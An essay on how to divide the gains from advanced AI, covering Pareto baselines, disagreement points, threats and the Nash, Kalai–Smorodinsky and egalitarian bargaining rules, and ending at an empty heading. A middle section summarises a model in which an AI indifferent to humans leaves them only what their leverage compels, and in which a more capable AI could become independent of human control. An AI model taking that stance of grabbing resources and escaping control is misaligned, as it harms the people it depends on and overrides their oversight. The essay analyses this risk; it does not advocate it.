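# How to Divide the Gains from Advanced AI: Baselines and Division Rules for Settlements That Leave Everyone Better Off

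## What does it mean for everyone to gain from AI?

If AI systems come to do most of the work that people do now, the world's supply of goods, energy and other resources could grow many times over. Someone would then have to decide how to divide the increase among countries, companies and people. A natural minimum condition is that the division should leave everyone better off. Economists have a precise version of this condition, but many different divisions would satisfy it.

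### The basic terms

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A party is better off if it prefers the new outcome, whether or not it has more money. *Pareto principle* (Miller, 1998) gives the example of several people who divide a basket of apples, peaches and cherries, then swap fruit so that some enjoy their share more and nobody enjoys theirs less.

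The condition concerns what actually happens to people. Suppose AI doubles a country's income and puts a tenth of its workers out of a job. The winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but until they do so the change is not a Pareto improvement. (Economists call the weaker condition, under which compensation only has to be possible, the Kaldor–Hicks criterion.)

An outcome is Pareto efficient when no Pareto improvement on it is possible, and the Pareto frontier is the set of all efficient outcomes. *Evaluating outcomes*, part of CORE Econ's online economics textbook, illustrates this with two farmers who each choose between a pesticide and a gentler form of pest control. If both choose the gentler method, they get 3 each; if both choose the pesticide, they get 2 each; if only one uses the pesticide, that farmer gets 4 and the other gets 1. All the outcomes are on the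 frontier except 2–2, which both farmers like less than 3–3. The Pareto criterion cannot rank 3–3 against 4–1, since moving from either one to the other makes one farmer worse off. An efficient outcome can leave people starving. CORE Econ notes that even a very unequal distribution of food is efficient if none of it goes to waste and everyone who eats it gets at least some enjoyment from it.

The baseline is the point from which we measure gains and losses. A worker whose pay rises from $50,000 to $55,000 has gained $5,000 relative to last year's pay, but lost $5,000 relative to a $60,000 offer from another employer. The surplus is the total value the parties get from a deal minus the total they would get without it. If a seller would accept as little as $5,000 for a car and a buyer would pay up to $8,000, a sale creates a surplus of $3,000, whatever price they agree on.

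Utility is a number for how much a party values an outcome. Under linear utility, every extra unit of resources adds the same amount, so going from 1 unit to 2 is worth as much as going from 100 to 101. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling adds the same amount, so going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 100 to 200. Logarithmic utility fits the common observation that an extra dollar matters less to people the more money they have. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, infers that moving money from rich people to poor people may raise total welfare without raising total wealth.

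### Drexler's argument from abundance

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks that large enough gains from AI would remove much of the incentive to fight over resources. He made the case with diagrams in a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference in London, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and returned to it in a 2024 essay with the same title. He calls the set of outcomes in which all parties see very large gains "Paretotopia."

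He starts with two parties and a fixed quantity of resources, set at 1, so whatever one party gains, the other loses. Measuring these gains and losses in utility changes their size, because a poor party may lose more from a transfer than a rich party gains, but the two parties still want opposite things.

Next he lets the total grow by half. Both sides can now gain, but a greedy side can still leave the other worse off. If each starts with 0.5 and one takes 90% of the new total of 1.5, it gets 1.35 and the other gets 0.15, far less than the 0.5 it started with.

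Then he supposes the total grows a thousandfold, from 1 to 1,000. If one side takes 90%, it gets 900 and the other gets 100, which is 200 times the 0.5 it had before.

| Total resources | Even split | One side takes 90% of the total | One side takes all the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.1 | no growth to take |
| 1.5 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 1.35 and 0.15 | 1 and 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 500 and 500 | 900 and 100 | 999.5 and 0.5 |

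In the talk, Drexler points out that which of the last two columns is greedier depends on the amount of growth. Taking 90% of the total is greedier than taking all the growth when growth is 50%, but less greedy when growth is thousandfold. No one faces this choice under ordinary economic growth, because at the 3.5% a year he gives for the world economy, a 50% increase takes about twelve years and a thousandfold increase about two hundred.

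Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of a side's resources adds the same amount of utility. Going from 0.5 units to 500 is almost ten doublings, and going from 500 to 900 adds another 0.85 of a doubling. A side that settles for half of the 1,000 units therefore gets about 92% of the utility gain it would get from taking 90%.

Drexler acknowledges a problem with this argument in a footnote to the 2024 essay. Under logarithmic utility, going from a 50% share to a 90% share is worth 0.85 of a doubling whatever the size of the total, so a party with this utility function would want the bigger share just as much after the expansion as before. Drexler replies that people do not really have this utility function. Someone living on $100,000 a year would be far more eager to double that to $200,000 than to turn a windfall of $100 million into $200 million, though the formula treats the two steps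 as equal. The argument therefore depends on how the outcomes look today to people making one large decision in advance.

That seems right as psychology, although he offers no data for it. It also suggests that the effect may not last, because a party that has grown used to 100 units may come to see its neighbour's 900 much as people see richer neighbours now.

Part of the argument holds even without the psychology, because grabbing is risky. Drexler says that a party which reaches for nearly everything will provoke conflict it could have avoided. Suppose that a side reaching for 90% either gets it or falls back to the 0.5 units it started with. Under logarithmic utility and 50% growth, the attempt beats a guaranteed even split as long as the chance of failure is below about 59%. With thousandfold growth, that threshold drops to about 8%, because the side has much more to lose. Under linear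 utility, the threshold in the thousandfold case would be about 44%. If a failed grab still left the side with 100 units, it could tolerate a risk of about 27% even under logarithmic utility. Drexler's conclusion is therefore strongest for parties that care about orders of magnitude and expect a fight to be ruinous.

Drexler also grants that abundance does less for status, power and security than for consumption. Status depends on positional goods, whose value lies in ranking above other people. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a blog post on Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, gives the example of coming first in a contest, which stays scarce however rich everyone becomes. Drexler thinks growth softens the problem because the rich can keep their lead while everyone lives well. He imagines billionaires building starships while the global poor have only orbital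 spacecraft. He is less comfortable with the desire for power over others, which the essay calls "problematic".

On security, he asserts that unequal parties can still defend themselves reliably, so one side's resources need not threaten the other, but he puts the detailed case beyond the scope of the essay. This is a large gap, because if 900 units would let one side disarm the other, the other side keeps its 100 units only as long as its neighbour chooses not to take them.

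### Two parties and a thousand units

In a small example of the problem of shares, Party A has 9 units of resources and 200 people, and Party B has 1 unit and 800 people. The average person in A therefore has 36 times as much as the average person in B. A settlement over AI would give the two parties 1,000 units to divide.

If the baseline is today's holdings, A must get at least 9 units and B at least 1, so A's share can be anything from 9 to 999.

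| A gets | B gets | A's multiple of today | B's multiple of today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 991 | 1 | 991 |
| 500 | 500 | 56 | 500 |
| 900 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 999 | 1 | 111 | 1 |

Every row is a Pareto improvement, including the top row, where B takes the whole increase, and the bottom row, where A does. Requiring both parties to gain something would rule out only those two extremes. Requiring efficiency doesn't narrow the choice either, because any division that hands out all 1,000 units lies on the Pareto frontier as long as both parties always want more.

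The range is this wide because the total is so large. With today's 10 units, the only acceptable split is the existing one, 9 and 1. With 15 units, A could get anything from 9 to 14, so a third of the total is open to negotiation. With 1,000 units, 990 are open, or 99%. If the total is T, the open fraction is 1 − 10/T, which approaches 1 as T grows. A large total therefore makes it very easy to find a deal that improves on the present, but the Pareto test gives almost no guidance about which of these deals to pick.

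Drexler says in the talk that what matters is "some reasonable division of gains", but he gives no formula for what counts as reasonable, and people could easily disagree about it. The 900–100 row multiplies both parties' holdings by a hundred, so A keeps the 90% share of resources it has now. A might well call that neutral, but CORE Econ's *The rules of the game* reports from bargaining experiments that many people would judge it unfair for the person proposing a split to keep 90%.

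Leaving the division to markets would not settle who gains, because what each side can buy depends on what it owns at the start. If B enters the market with 1 unit and A with 999, B can buy very little, however badly its 800 people need things. Goldstein and Salib argue that early ownership of a resource need not determine who ends up with it, because trade moves resources to whoever values them most, and they point out that neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. But under the welfare theorems they cite, competitive markets can reach any efficient allocation only if the initial distribution is suitable, and the theorems don't determine which distribution to choose. For that, Goldstein and Salib themselves turn to taxes and transfers.

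### Better off than what?

So far the baseline has been what the parties have now. Drexler also uses this baseline, describing paretotopian outcomes as ones that leave almost everyone better off, and almost no one worse off, "compared to the current state". This is looser than a Pareto improvement, which leaves no one worse off. Today's holdings are observable, but they set a very low bar if AI is going to make the parties richer with or without a settlement. A party could then do better than today and still get less than it would have had by walking away.

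Another starting point is the no-interaction baseline, which is what each party would have if the other did not exist or had never dealt with it. Some of A's 9 units may come from trade with B, in which case A would have had less than 9 on its own. If A once took land from B, then B might have had more than 1. This baseline suits the mutual advantage view of justice, which *Distributive Justice* attributes to Thomas Hobbes, James Buchanan and David Gauthier. On this view, people owe justice only to rational agents with whom they interact to mutual benefit. To judge whether an interaction benefits both sides, one has to estimate what each would have had without it. Nobody can observe that, and the longer two societies have dealt with each other, the more guesswork the estimate takes.

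The starting point that matters most to negotiators is usually the disagreement point, which is what each party would get if talks failed. This can differ greatly from what each party has today. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes two great powers with 10 units each. Without a deal, each has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units while the other falls to 1. Under logarithmic utility, that gamble is worth as much to each power as a guaranteed 100 units. A power should therefore reject an offer of 50 units, even though that is five times what it has now. The range of acceptable splits is still enormous, from 1% to 99% of the total, but each side's minimum is ten times its present holdings.

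The fallback can also determine who gets most of the gain. CORE Econ's *Lessons on the impact of institutions on efficiency and fairness* describes Angela, who grows grain, and Bruno, who claims part of it. When Bruno can force her to work, Angela gets 15 of the 46 bushels (33%). Bruno takes the entire surplus, so she is no better off than she would be under her fallback. When legislation gives her a good alternative and the two then negotiate, she gets 32 of the 46 bushels (70%). Both outcomes are Pareto efficient.

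None of these starting points describes what a party ought to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of exploitation distinguishes between leaving a person worse off than she was and leaving her worse off than she was entitled to be. It reports that most philosophers think a deal can benefit both sides and still exploit one of them, because its terms are unfair. *Trade, Exploitation, and the Problem of Unequal Opportunity Costs* (2021) finds it implausible that parties should get more of the benefits of cooperation because they have better outside options, and considers a hypothetical baseline that treats the parties' outside options as equally valuable. In the running example, such a baseline would remove any bargaining advantage A had from being better able to do without a deal.

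## What does each party get if there is no deal?

The simplest way to get from disagreement points to shares is to give each party its fallback and then split the surplus equally. If A's fallback is *a* units and B's is *b*, a settlement worth 1,000 units creates a surplus of 1,000 − *a* − *b*. A's share is then

*a* + (1,000 − *a* − *b*) / 2 = (1,000 + *a* − *b*) / 2

B's share is the same expression with *a* and *b* swapped. The formula assumes that each party values every unit equally and that the two parties can divide the total however they like. Under those conditions, any bargaining rule that treats them alike gives these shares.

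| If talks fail | A's fallback | B's fallback | A's share of the deal | B's share of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep what they have today | 9 | 1 | 504 | 496 |
| A produces 700 units alone | 700 | 1 | 849.5 | 150.5 |
| B sabotages A's production | 100 | 0 | 550 | 450 |

In the first row, A has nine times as much as B today but gets only 8 units more than B from the deal, because both fallbacks are tiny compared with the total. In the second row, A has enough data centres and power plants to produce 700 units without B's help, and its share rises to 849.5. In the third row, B can wreck most of that production, though it would lose its own 1 unit by doing so. Being able to do this raises B's share by 299.5 units, even if B never does it.

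Only the difference between the fallbacks affects how much each party gets from a deal. A gains half a unit for every unit it adds to its own fallback or removes from B's, so in bargaining, harming B's fallback helps A as much as improving its own.

The threat of sabotage also makes cooperation look more valuable than it is. The settlement still produces 1,000 units, but the surplus rises from 299 to 900. B now claims half of that surplus, though most of it comes from avoiding damage that B itself would do.

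### Choosing a threat

The economists Houba and Bolt define threats as actions outside the negotiating room that affect everyone's bargaining position, such as a union announcing a strike or a country announcing a trade war. Carrying out the threat usually hurts the side that made it too, but making it can still get that side a better deal if the other side would be hurt more. By the formula above, a threat that would harm the threatener by *c* and the target by *h* raises the threatener's share by (*h* − *c*) / 2.

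The mathematician John Nash made the choice of threats part of bargaining theory in a 1953 paper. An earlier version, Nash (1950), *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, derives the solution in two ways, from a set of axioms and from a model of the negotiation. In the model, each side first commits to what it will do if talks fail. Once both threats are known, each side demands a share. If the demands are compatible, both sides get what they asked for. Otherwise, they carry out their threats, and the resulting pair of payoffs is called the threat point.

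Both parties want a deal, but their interests in the choice of threats are directly opposed. A looks for the threat that makes *a* − *b*, its own fallback minus B's, as large as possible, and B looks for the threat that makes it as small as possible.

Suppose A can respond to the sabotage threat by planning to spend 100 units on defences, which would cut the damage from 600 units to 200. A's fallback becomes 400 and B's is still 0, so in a deal A gets 700 units and B gets 300. Neither can do better by changing its plan, because A would get 550 without the defences and B would get 200.5 without the sabotage. Both sides are now preparing for a conflict that would leave them with a total of 400 units, compared with 701 if they left each other alone.

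If the parties settle, they avoid those losses, but they may already have paid for weapons and defences. If A had no defences, B would gain overall by spending up to 299.5 units on the means of sabotage.

Nash's model also assumes that something forces the parties to carry out their threats. If talks failed, B would do better to keep its 1 unit than to spend it wrecking A's plants. A might therefore treat the threat as a bluff, unless B has made it impossible to back down.

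Later theorists proposed several other ways of handling threats. In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) point out that the earlier solutions all give the same result when the players can pay each other. They split a game into a cooperative part, in which the players have identical interests, and a competitive part, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Kalai and Kalai (2013) develop the resulting solution, known as the cooperative-competitive or "CoCo" value, in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*. In the example with defences, the cooperative part gives each side 500 units and the competitive part moves 200 from B to A, so A again gets 700 and B gets 300.

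This can be quite reasonable when the threat is ordinary competition. Suppose Alice and Bob sell hot dogs. If both go to the beach, Alice earns $100 and Bob earns $50. If Bob goes to the airport instead, Alice earns $200 and Bob still earns $50. Under the CoCo value, Alice pays Bob $50 to go to the airport, leaving her with $150 and him with $100. Each makes $50 more than they would by competing.

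The same rule rewards extortion. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, Diffractor considers a player who acquires an option it doesn't want to use but its opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid. The CoCo value lets that player demand $500. If everyone expected to divide gains this way, they would all have a reason to invent worse ways to hurt each other.

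### A peaceful deal can leave the weaker side worse off

A bargain guarantees each party only what it would get if talks failed. If the stronger party can lower the weaker party's fallback enough, the weaker party may accept a deal that leaves it with less than it had before the two met. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a simple model to study when this would happen to humans bargaining with AI systems.

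In the model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. The no-interaction baseline for humans is what they had before AI. Humans can now match it with only part of the resources, because AI makes resources more productive in human hands. With the utility function Mohseni uses for computations, humans need a 10% share if AI makes resources ten times as productive. Humans' disagreement payoff can be lower than this baseline, since they might lose a fight with the AI, or the AI might outbid them for land, energy and materials.

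An AI that doesn't care about humans will give them resources only if it has to, and Mohseni identifies two kinds of leverage that could force it to. One is dependence, measured as the fraction of its output the AI would lose without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. The other is the damage humans could do if talks failed, measured as a fraction of the AI's full-capacity output. The AI will accept a deal that leaves humans better off than before only if the two fractions add up to more than the share humans need. If humans need 10%, an AI that would lose 5% of its output without them and another 2% in a conflict would reject every such deal.

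Enough leverage makes a good deal possible but doesn't guarantee it. An AI with overwhelming bargaining power gives humans either their disagreement payoff or whatever keeps them working, whichever is higher. Suppose humans need 10% of resources to match their old payoff, would lose half of that payoff if talks failed, and will keep working for a 2% share. Even if the AI could produce nothing without them, they would end up with about 4%, which is worth no more to them than a breakdown in talks.

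Greater capability does not by itself make the AI less dependent on humans, because what it gets with their help and what it gets without it grow by the same factor. It does reduce the leverage humans have from being able to do damage, unless the damage they can do grows as fast as the AI's output.

Once both kinds of leverage are gone, humans stay above their baseline only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni represents care as the weight α that the AI puts on the human payoff, with 1 − α on its own goal. For a fully independent AI, α must be at least

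κ*x* / (κ*x* + *b*)

where κ is how much the AI can achieve with one unit of resources, *x* is the share humans need, and *b* is their payoff before AI. If κ grows while the other two stay fixed, the required weight approaches 1. (Particular values of α mean little, as Mohseni notes, because they depend on the units in which we measure the two payoffs.)

The claim that AI would need near-perfect alignment depends on the premise that, as AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to it relative to its value to humans. Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals, and it could be false. If AI makes human resources more productive as fast as it becomes more capable itself, the required weight can stay well below 1.

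Mohseni also assumes, but does not show, that more capable AI will depend less on humans, have more bargaining power and have less to fear from a conflict. But new tasks for human workers might keep AI dependent on them, and an AI that could get everything it wanted without using human resources would leave humans at their baseline even if talks failed. I can imagine humans losing leverage over AI that can do all human work and run its own supply chain, but the model gives no evidence on when, or whether, such AI will exist.

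The gap between the two baselines does not depend on these assumptions, and it also matters between groups of people. If AI remains a tool, whoever controls it is the stronger party. Mohseni also shows that being needed does not guarantee a group any gain if others can supply the same thing. When several identical groups offer an input, they undercut each other until each gets only its disagreement payoff. Even if A needs B's 800 people as a group, they could gain nothing if A can make one half compete against the other.

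### Should the starting point include coercion?

David Gauthier and James Buchanan shared the mutual advantage view of justice but disagreed about the starting point for bargaining. Gauthier, a philosopher writing in the 1980s, excluded from that starting point anything a party had gained by making the other worse off through their dealings. On his view, B's sabotage would not count, and A would get 849.5 units.

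The same test applies to A. Suppose 200 of the 700 units A could produce alone come from land it took from B, and B could have produced 50 units on that land. The corrected fallbacks are 500 for A and 51 for B, so A's share drops to 724.5.

Buchanan, an economist writing in the 1970s, set each party's fallback at what it could keep in a world without enforceable rights, after its chosen spending on attack and defence. Suppose that without a deal B would raid A for 100 units and A would spend another 100 on guards. A's fallback is then 500 and B's is 101, and A gets 699.5 from the deal. Gauthier would leave both the raids and the guards out of the fallbacks.

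Much of the disagreement is about which agreements would last. Gauthier describes masters who free their slaves and expect them to go on serving voluntarily. Once the masters give up force, the former slaves have no reason to keep to terms they accepted only because of it. The argument on Buchanan's side is that a party that could do better by fighting has no reason to keep to a deal that ignores its strength. The relative seriousness of these worries depends on whether the power to harm survives the agreement. A cannot safely ignore B's saboteurs if they can strike at any time, but if A's defences will soon make them harmless, A will want to reopen a deal that compensated B for holding back.

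Gauthier's starting point requires someone to work out what each party would have had without coercion, and to get powerful parties to accept the answer. Buchanan's is closer to what people can observe, but it rewards parties for being dangerous and so gives them a reason to arm before talks begin.

### Rules that resist threats

Bargaining theorists can also try to change the rule so that parties don't gain from making threats. Diffractor suggests using a fallback in which each party does what is best for itself, given what the other is doing. More precisely, the fallback is a correlated equilibrium, in which the parties may also coordinate using a shared random signal. B would lose a unit by sabotaging A, so it would not do so under this rule, and A would get 849.5.

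Small changes in B's motives could overturn this result. If sabotage left B with 2 units instead of 0, it would become B's best move, and A's share would fall to 549. B therefore has a reason to develop, or pretend to have, a taste for sabotage. Diffractor acknowledges that there are usually many such equilibria, with no obvious way to choose among them, and that it is unclear how to extend the rule to more than two parties. A commenter on the post objects that a party free to choose its policy in advance might well commit to a threat that it would not want to carry out later.

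Diffractor's next proposal, from September 2022, was the ROSE value (short for "random-order surplus extraction"). With two parties, a coin toss decides who moves first. The first mover commits to an offer just good enough for the other to accept, assuming the other does what is best for itself. Each party's ROSE value is the average of what it gets by moving first and by moving second. When A can produce 700 units alone, it can keep 999 if it moves first and gets 700 if B moves first, so its ROSE value is 849.5.

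Now suppose B can destroy 600 of A's units whatever A does. A loses the same amount whether it accepts or refuses B's offer, so the damage gives it no extra reason to accept, and its ROSE value stays at 849.5. But B could instead threaten to destroy the units only if A refuses. B then needs to leave A only 100 units when B moves first, and A's average falls to 549.5, slightly less than the 550 it gets under Nash's rule. Diffractor concedes that conditional threats like this still work, and extortionists would normally make threats of this kind.

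ROSE does limit how much A can lose. Suppose B could threaten A with harm as bad as losing 1,000 units, so that A's fallback is −1,000. Under Nash's rule, with B's fallback at 0, A would get nothing from the settlement. Under ROSE, the most B can demand when it moves first is the whole 1,000 units, so A still averages 499.5.

This protection disadvantages parties with poor alternatives. Suppose a baker has already baked a loaf and has only one possible customer. If the customer's only decision is how much to pay, and the baker would otherwise throw the loaf away, the ROSE price is one cent. The baker can recover the cost of the flour only by agreeing on a price before baking. A country that had already handed over its data or minerals could be in the same position. The theory also has gaps. When the parties can't pay each other in a common unit, ROSE can select several different divisions,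 and Diffractor has not proved that it always selects at least one.

### Fixing the baseline by date

A simpler defence against manipulation is to measure the baseline on a fixed date. If the parties use today's holdings of 9 and 1, A gets 504 units whatever weapons or power plants either side builds afterwards. The date should already have passed when the parties announce it, because a future date would give them time to stockpile resources or damage each other.

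But fixing the baseline at an earlier date doesn't change what the parties can do. If A later becomes able to produce 700 units alone, it will prefer walking away to taking 504. Raising A's share to keep it in the deal would make the division depend on its current fallback again. B could also still sabotage A, even if the formula no longer rewarded sabotage. The parties would need a way to enforce the settlement against whichever of them had grown stronger.

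This favours agreeing early, while the two fallbacks are still close to 9 and 1. Mohseni similarly recommends binding AI to the terms of later deals before humans lose the power to stop it from becoming independent. A later commitment would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

The parties would also have to bargain over the date. A would prefer a date after it had built its data centres, and B would prefer an earlier one. Even an early date protects whatever people had seized by then. If A took B's land before that date, the baseline counts the land as A's, and correcting for that requires the kind of historical estimate that a fixed date was supposed to avoid.

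## How do the main bargaining rules split the same gains?

Splitting a surplus equally is simple when every unit is worth the same to both parties. If each extra unit is worth less to a party than the last, the parties first have to decide what counts as an equal gain. The best-known answers are John Nash's 1950 rule, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's 1975 rule, and Kalai's 1977 egalitarian rule.

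### The bargaining problem

A two-party bargaining problem consists of a disagreement point, now measured in utility, and a feasible set of all the utility pairs the parties could reach by agreement. A bargaining solution is a function that picks one feasible pair for each problem.

Theorists usually assume that the feasible set is convex, so that if two outcomes are possible, so is any weighted average of them. *The Two Person Bargaining Problem* (Narahari, 2012) justifies this assumption by pointing out that the parties could agree to choose between the two outcomes at random, which would give them the average in expectation.

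Let *G* be A's utility from the deal minus its utility at the disagreement point, and let *H* be the same for B.

- Nash's rule picks the outcome that makes *G* × *H* as large as possible, with neither party below its fallback.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule first finds the largest gain each party could make if the other got only its fallback. It then picks the efficient outcome that gives both parties the same fraction of their largest gains.
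- The egalitarian rule sets *G* = *H* and makes both as large as possible.

With linear utility and fallbacks of 9 units for A and 1 for B, all three rules give A 504 units and B 496, the same as an equal split of the surplus. Each party gains 495. These equal gains have the largest product, and they are the same fraction of each party's largest possible gain.

### The same gains under logarithmic utility

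If utility is logarithmic, we can measure gains in doublings. When A gets *x* units, its gain is log₂(*x*/9) and B's is log₂(1,000 − *x*).

For Nash's rule, we maximize the product of these two expressions. Setting its derivative to zero gives

*x* ln(*x*/9) = (1,000 − *x*) ln(1,000 − *x*)

At *x* = 590, both sides of the equation equal about 2,467, so A gets about 590 units and B about 410. The product of their gains is about 52.4, compared with 52.0 for a 504–496 split and 44.1 for a 900–100 split.

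The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same share of its largest possible gain. A could get at most 999 units, which is 6.79 doublings of its fallback, and B could get at most 991, which is 9.95 doublings. The rule therefore gives A 567 units and B 433, so each gets about 88% of its maximum doublings.

For the egalitarian rule, we set log₂(*x*/9) equal to log₂(1,000 − *x*). This means *x*/9 = 1,000 − *x*, so *x* = 900.

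| Rule | A's units | B's units | A's doublings | B's doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 590 | 410 | 6.03 | 8.68 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 567 | 433 | 5.98 | 8.76 |
| Egalitarian | 900 | 100 | 6.64 | 6.64 |

Despite its name, the egalitarian rule produces the least equal division. It equalizes gains in utility, and under logarithmic utility two parties gain equally when their holdings grow by the same factor, so A keeps its nine-to-one lead. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, remark that "libertarian" might be a better name, and that experimenters tend to call the rule "equal gains".

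With a million units to divide, the egalitarian rule would still give A 90%. Nash's rule would give A about 54% and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule about 53%, because under these two rules the difference between the fallbacks matters less as the total grows.

### Why Nash's rule multiplies the gains

Nash derived his rule from axioms, which are properties that he thought any reasonable solution should have. In Narahari's version there are five:

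- Efficiency: the outcome lies on the Pareto frontier.
- Individual rationality: neither party gets less than its fallback.
- Symmetry: if the two parties are in identical positions, they get identical payoffs.
- Scale invariance: changing the units in which we measure one party's utility does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing outcomes that the parties would not have chosen does not change the agreement.

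Nash's rule is the only one that satisfies all five. To prove this, we can rescale both utilities so that the fallbacks are 0 and the outcome with the largest product is (1, 1). Every feasible outcome then has utilities that add up to at most 2, because if one had a higher sum, mixing a little of it with (1, 1) would produce a product above 1. Consider a larger problem in which every pair of non-negative utilities adding up to at most 2 is feasible. This problem is symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency require (1, 1). The original problem has only some of these outcomes but still includes (1, 1), so independence of irrelevant alternatives requires (1, 1) there too. Scale invariance lets us convert back to the original units.

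### Can we compare one party's utility with another's?

Of the three rules, only the egalitarian rule violates scale invariance, the axiom that rescaling one party's utilities should not change which agreement is chosen. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch 2012) describes two views of what utilities mean. On one view, a party's utilities represent only its own preferences, including its preferences among gambles. Multiplying them all by seven would change nothing real, so it makes no sense to say that A gained more than B. On the other view, utilities have a common scale, such as willingness to pay, which the egalitarian rule needs and the other two rules do not.

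Under the egalitarian rule, the choice of scale can greatly change the shares. Suppose an arbitrator tries to help B, perhaps because its people are poorer, by counting each of B's doublings twice as much as one of A's. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule give the same shares as before. But the egalitarian rule cuts B's share from 100 units to about 10.5, because B now reaches any given gain with half as many doublings and so needs fewer units to match A's gain.

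Even with an agreed scale, fairness can be defined in other ways. Rachmilevitch also considers equal sacrifice, which leaves each party equally far below the best it could have got. In the running example, equal sacrifice gives A 502 units and B 498. The utilitarian rule, which maximizes the sum of their utilities, gives them 500 each.

Rachmilevitch suggests guaranteeing each party at least the lowest payoff it would get under the egalitarian, equal-sacrifice and utilitarian rules. In the running example, this guarantee alone would allow A to get anything from 500 to 900 units. Rachmilevitch also proves that a rule must always give each party at least the smaller of its Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky payoffs if it is scale-invariant, meets the guarantee in every two-party problem, and doesn't jump when the problem changes slightly. Such a rule would give A between 567 and 590 units.

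### Options that nobody would choose

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a law prevents A from ever holding more than 700 units. Nash's rule already gave A only 590, so the law has no effect. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the law reduces A's share from 567 to about 471, because the rule compares each party's gain with the most it could have gained, and the law lowers that maximum for A.

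It isn't obvious which response is better. One could argue that the cap takes away nothing A was going to get. One could also argue that A was making a concession by accepting 567 when it could have hoped for 999, and that accepting 567 concedes less when the maximum is 700. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the parties a reason to fight over limits that seem unlikely to bind.

### How a party can lose when the options improve

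Kalai and Smorodinsky objected that Nash's rule can make a party worse off when the possibilities improve in that party's favour. Suppose two parties, A and B, get nothing without a deal and can divide their time among three joint projects. The first gives A 100 units of utility and B none, the second gives B 100 and A none, and the third gives each of them 75. The parties can't compensate each other afterwards. Under all three rules, they would spend all their time on the third project.

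A new AI system then makes a fourth project possible, which pays A 100 and B 70. This improves B's prospects, because if the parties spent three quarters of their time on the new project and a quarter on B's favourite, A would still get 75 and B would get 77.5. But Nash's rule selects the new project alone, because the product of its payoffs is 7,000, compared with 5,625 for the old agreement, and no mixture has a higher product. A's payoff therefore rises from 75 to 100, while B's falls from 75 to 70. The other two rules give each party about 77.

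Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with individual monotonicity. Under this axiom, B should not end up worse off if A's best possible payoff stays the same and the most B can get, for every payoff A might get, does not fall. Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* explains that no efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant rule can satisfy both axioms.

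This protection is limited because B can still lose if A's best possible payoff rises. Suppose the only project pays each party 100, and a new one would pay A 200 and B nothing. Under Nash's rule and the egalitarian rule, both parties still get 100. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A about 133 and B about 67, because A's best possible payoff is now twice B's. Only the egalitarian rule satisfies strong monotonicity: adding options never makes anyone worse off.

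| Property | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without comparing the parties' utilities | yes | yes | no |
| Unaffected by removing options nobody would choose | yes | no | yes |
| Nobody loses when options are added | no | only if the other party's best payoff stays the same | yes |

The egalitarian rule can also waste gains. If B can get at most 1 and A could get 2 without reducing B's gain, the rule still gives them 1 each.

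These problems arise when AI changes which combinations of payoffs are possible and the parties can't freely compensate each other. If AI only makes a single divisible total larger, all three rules give both parties more units, as long as each extra unit is worth no more to a party than the one before. In the four-project example, if A could pay B in a unit they both valued equally, they would choose the new project and get 85 each.

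AI may well create many such cases, because parties can't easily transfer things like security, political influence or the ability to use a technology. If the parties have agreed to apply Nash's rule after each advance, one may want to block an advance that could have benefited both, or might even leave its own capacity undeveloped. *Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints* (Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello, 2023) analyses a buyer who can bring different amounts of money to a negotiation. Under Nash's rule, the buyer would gain 58.2 points from the trade with a budget of 60 tokens but only 51.5 with a budget of 315.

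### Fear of failure lowers a party's share

Under Nash's rule, a party that is more averse to risk usually gets less. If A and B both have linear utility, A gets 504 units and B gets 496. If B's utility is logarithmic instead, B's share falls to about 163 and A's rises to about 837. If A's utility is logarithmic and B's is linear, A's share falls to about 235.

With logarithmic utility, B would be as happy with a guaranteed 31.5 units as with an even chance of 1 or 991. A modest share therefore gives B most of the utility it could hope to gain, and B has a lot to lose by holding out for more. A is willing to take bigger risks, so it can hold out for a larger share.

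We can measure this by asking what risk of breakdown each party would accept to get one more unit. Suppose both have logarithmic utility and the proposed division is 504–496. A would accept a risk of up to about 1 in 2,030, but B would accept only about 1 in 3,080 because its fallback is just 1 unit. As A's share grows, A accepts less risk and B accepts more, until both would accept about 1 in 2,470 at Nash's division of 590–410. B's low fallback therefore weakens its bargaining position, even though both parties have the same utility function.

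The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also penalizes caution, but less severely in this case, giving B about 218 units when A's utility is linear and B's is logarithmic. Under either rule, a party gains by appearing less afraid of failure than it is.

All of this assumes that the deal will hold. If it might collapse and leave B below its fallback, a cautious B would need a larger share before signing.

### More than two parties

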